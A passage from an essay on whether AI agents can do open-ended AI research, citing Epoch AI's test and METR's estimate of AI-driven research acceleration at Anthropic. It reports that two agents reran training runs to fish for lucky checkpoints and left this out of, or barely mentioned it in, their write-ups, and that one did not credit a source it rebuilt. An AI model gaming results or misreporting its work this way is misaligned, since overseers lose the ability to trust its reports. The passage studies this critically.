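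GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for slower training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to do well. Epoch AI's researchers discovered the reruns by checking the work, as Fable 5's final write-up barely mentioned them and Sol's omitted them.

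The AI models struggled with more than coming up with ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read about the human method during training, yet they still fell short of it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, but it did not acknowledge the source. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that AI's performance is improving very quickly, but the result is still a useful warning about an agent that selects among its own experiments and reports on the outcome.

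Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering themselves, but expert reviewers rejected the papers they wrote.

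AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, spent more than eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

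These findings are compatible because METR measured how quickly people and AI together improve models on well-specified tasks, while Epoch AI asked whether an agent could make a discovery alone. An AI system can save researchers a lot of time on programming and experiments before it can choose a good research question or judge an unexpected answer. In terms of the fighter example, e is already small for many tasks with a reliable test, and an agent can do much of that work without outside help. For open-ended research, e still appears to be large.

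METR's assessment also provided outside correction, from an organization that does not compete with Anthropic and had access no rival would get. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before the report was published, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Competition gave the company a reason to withhold evidence that other outsiders would need to check METR's conclusions.
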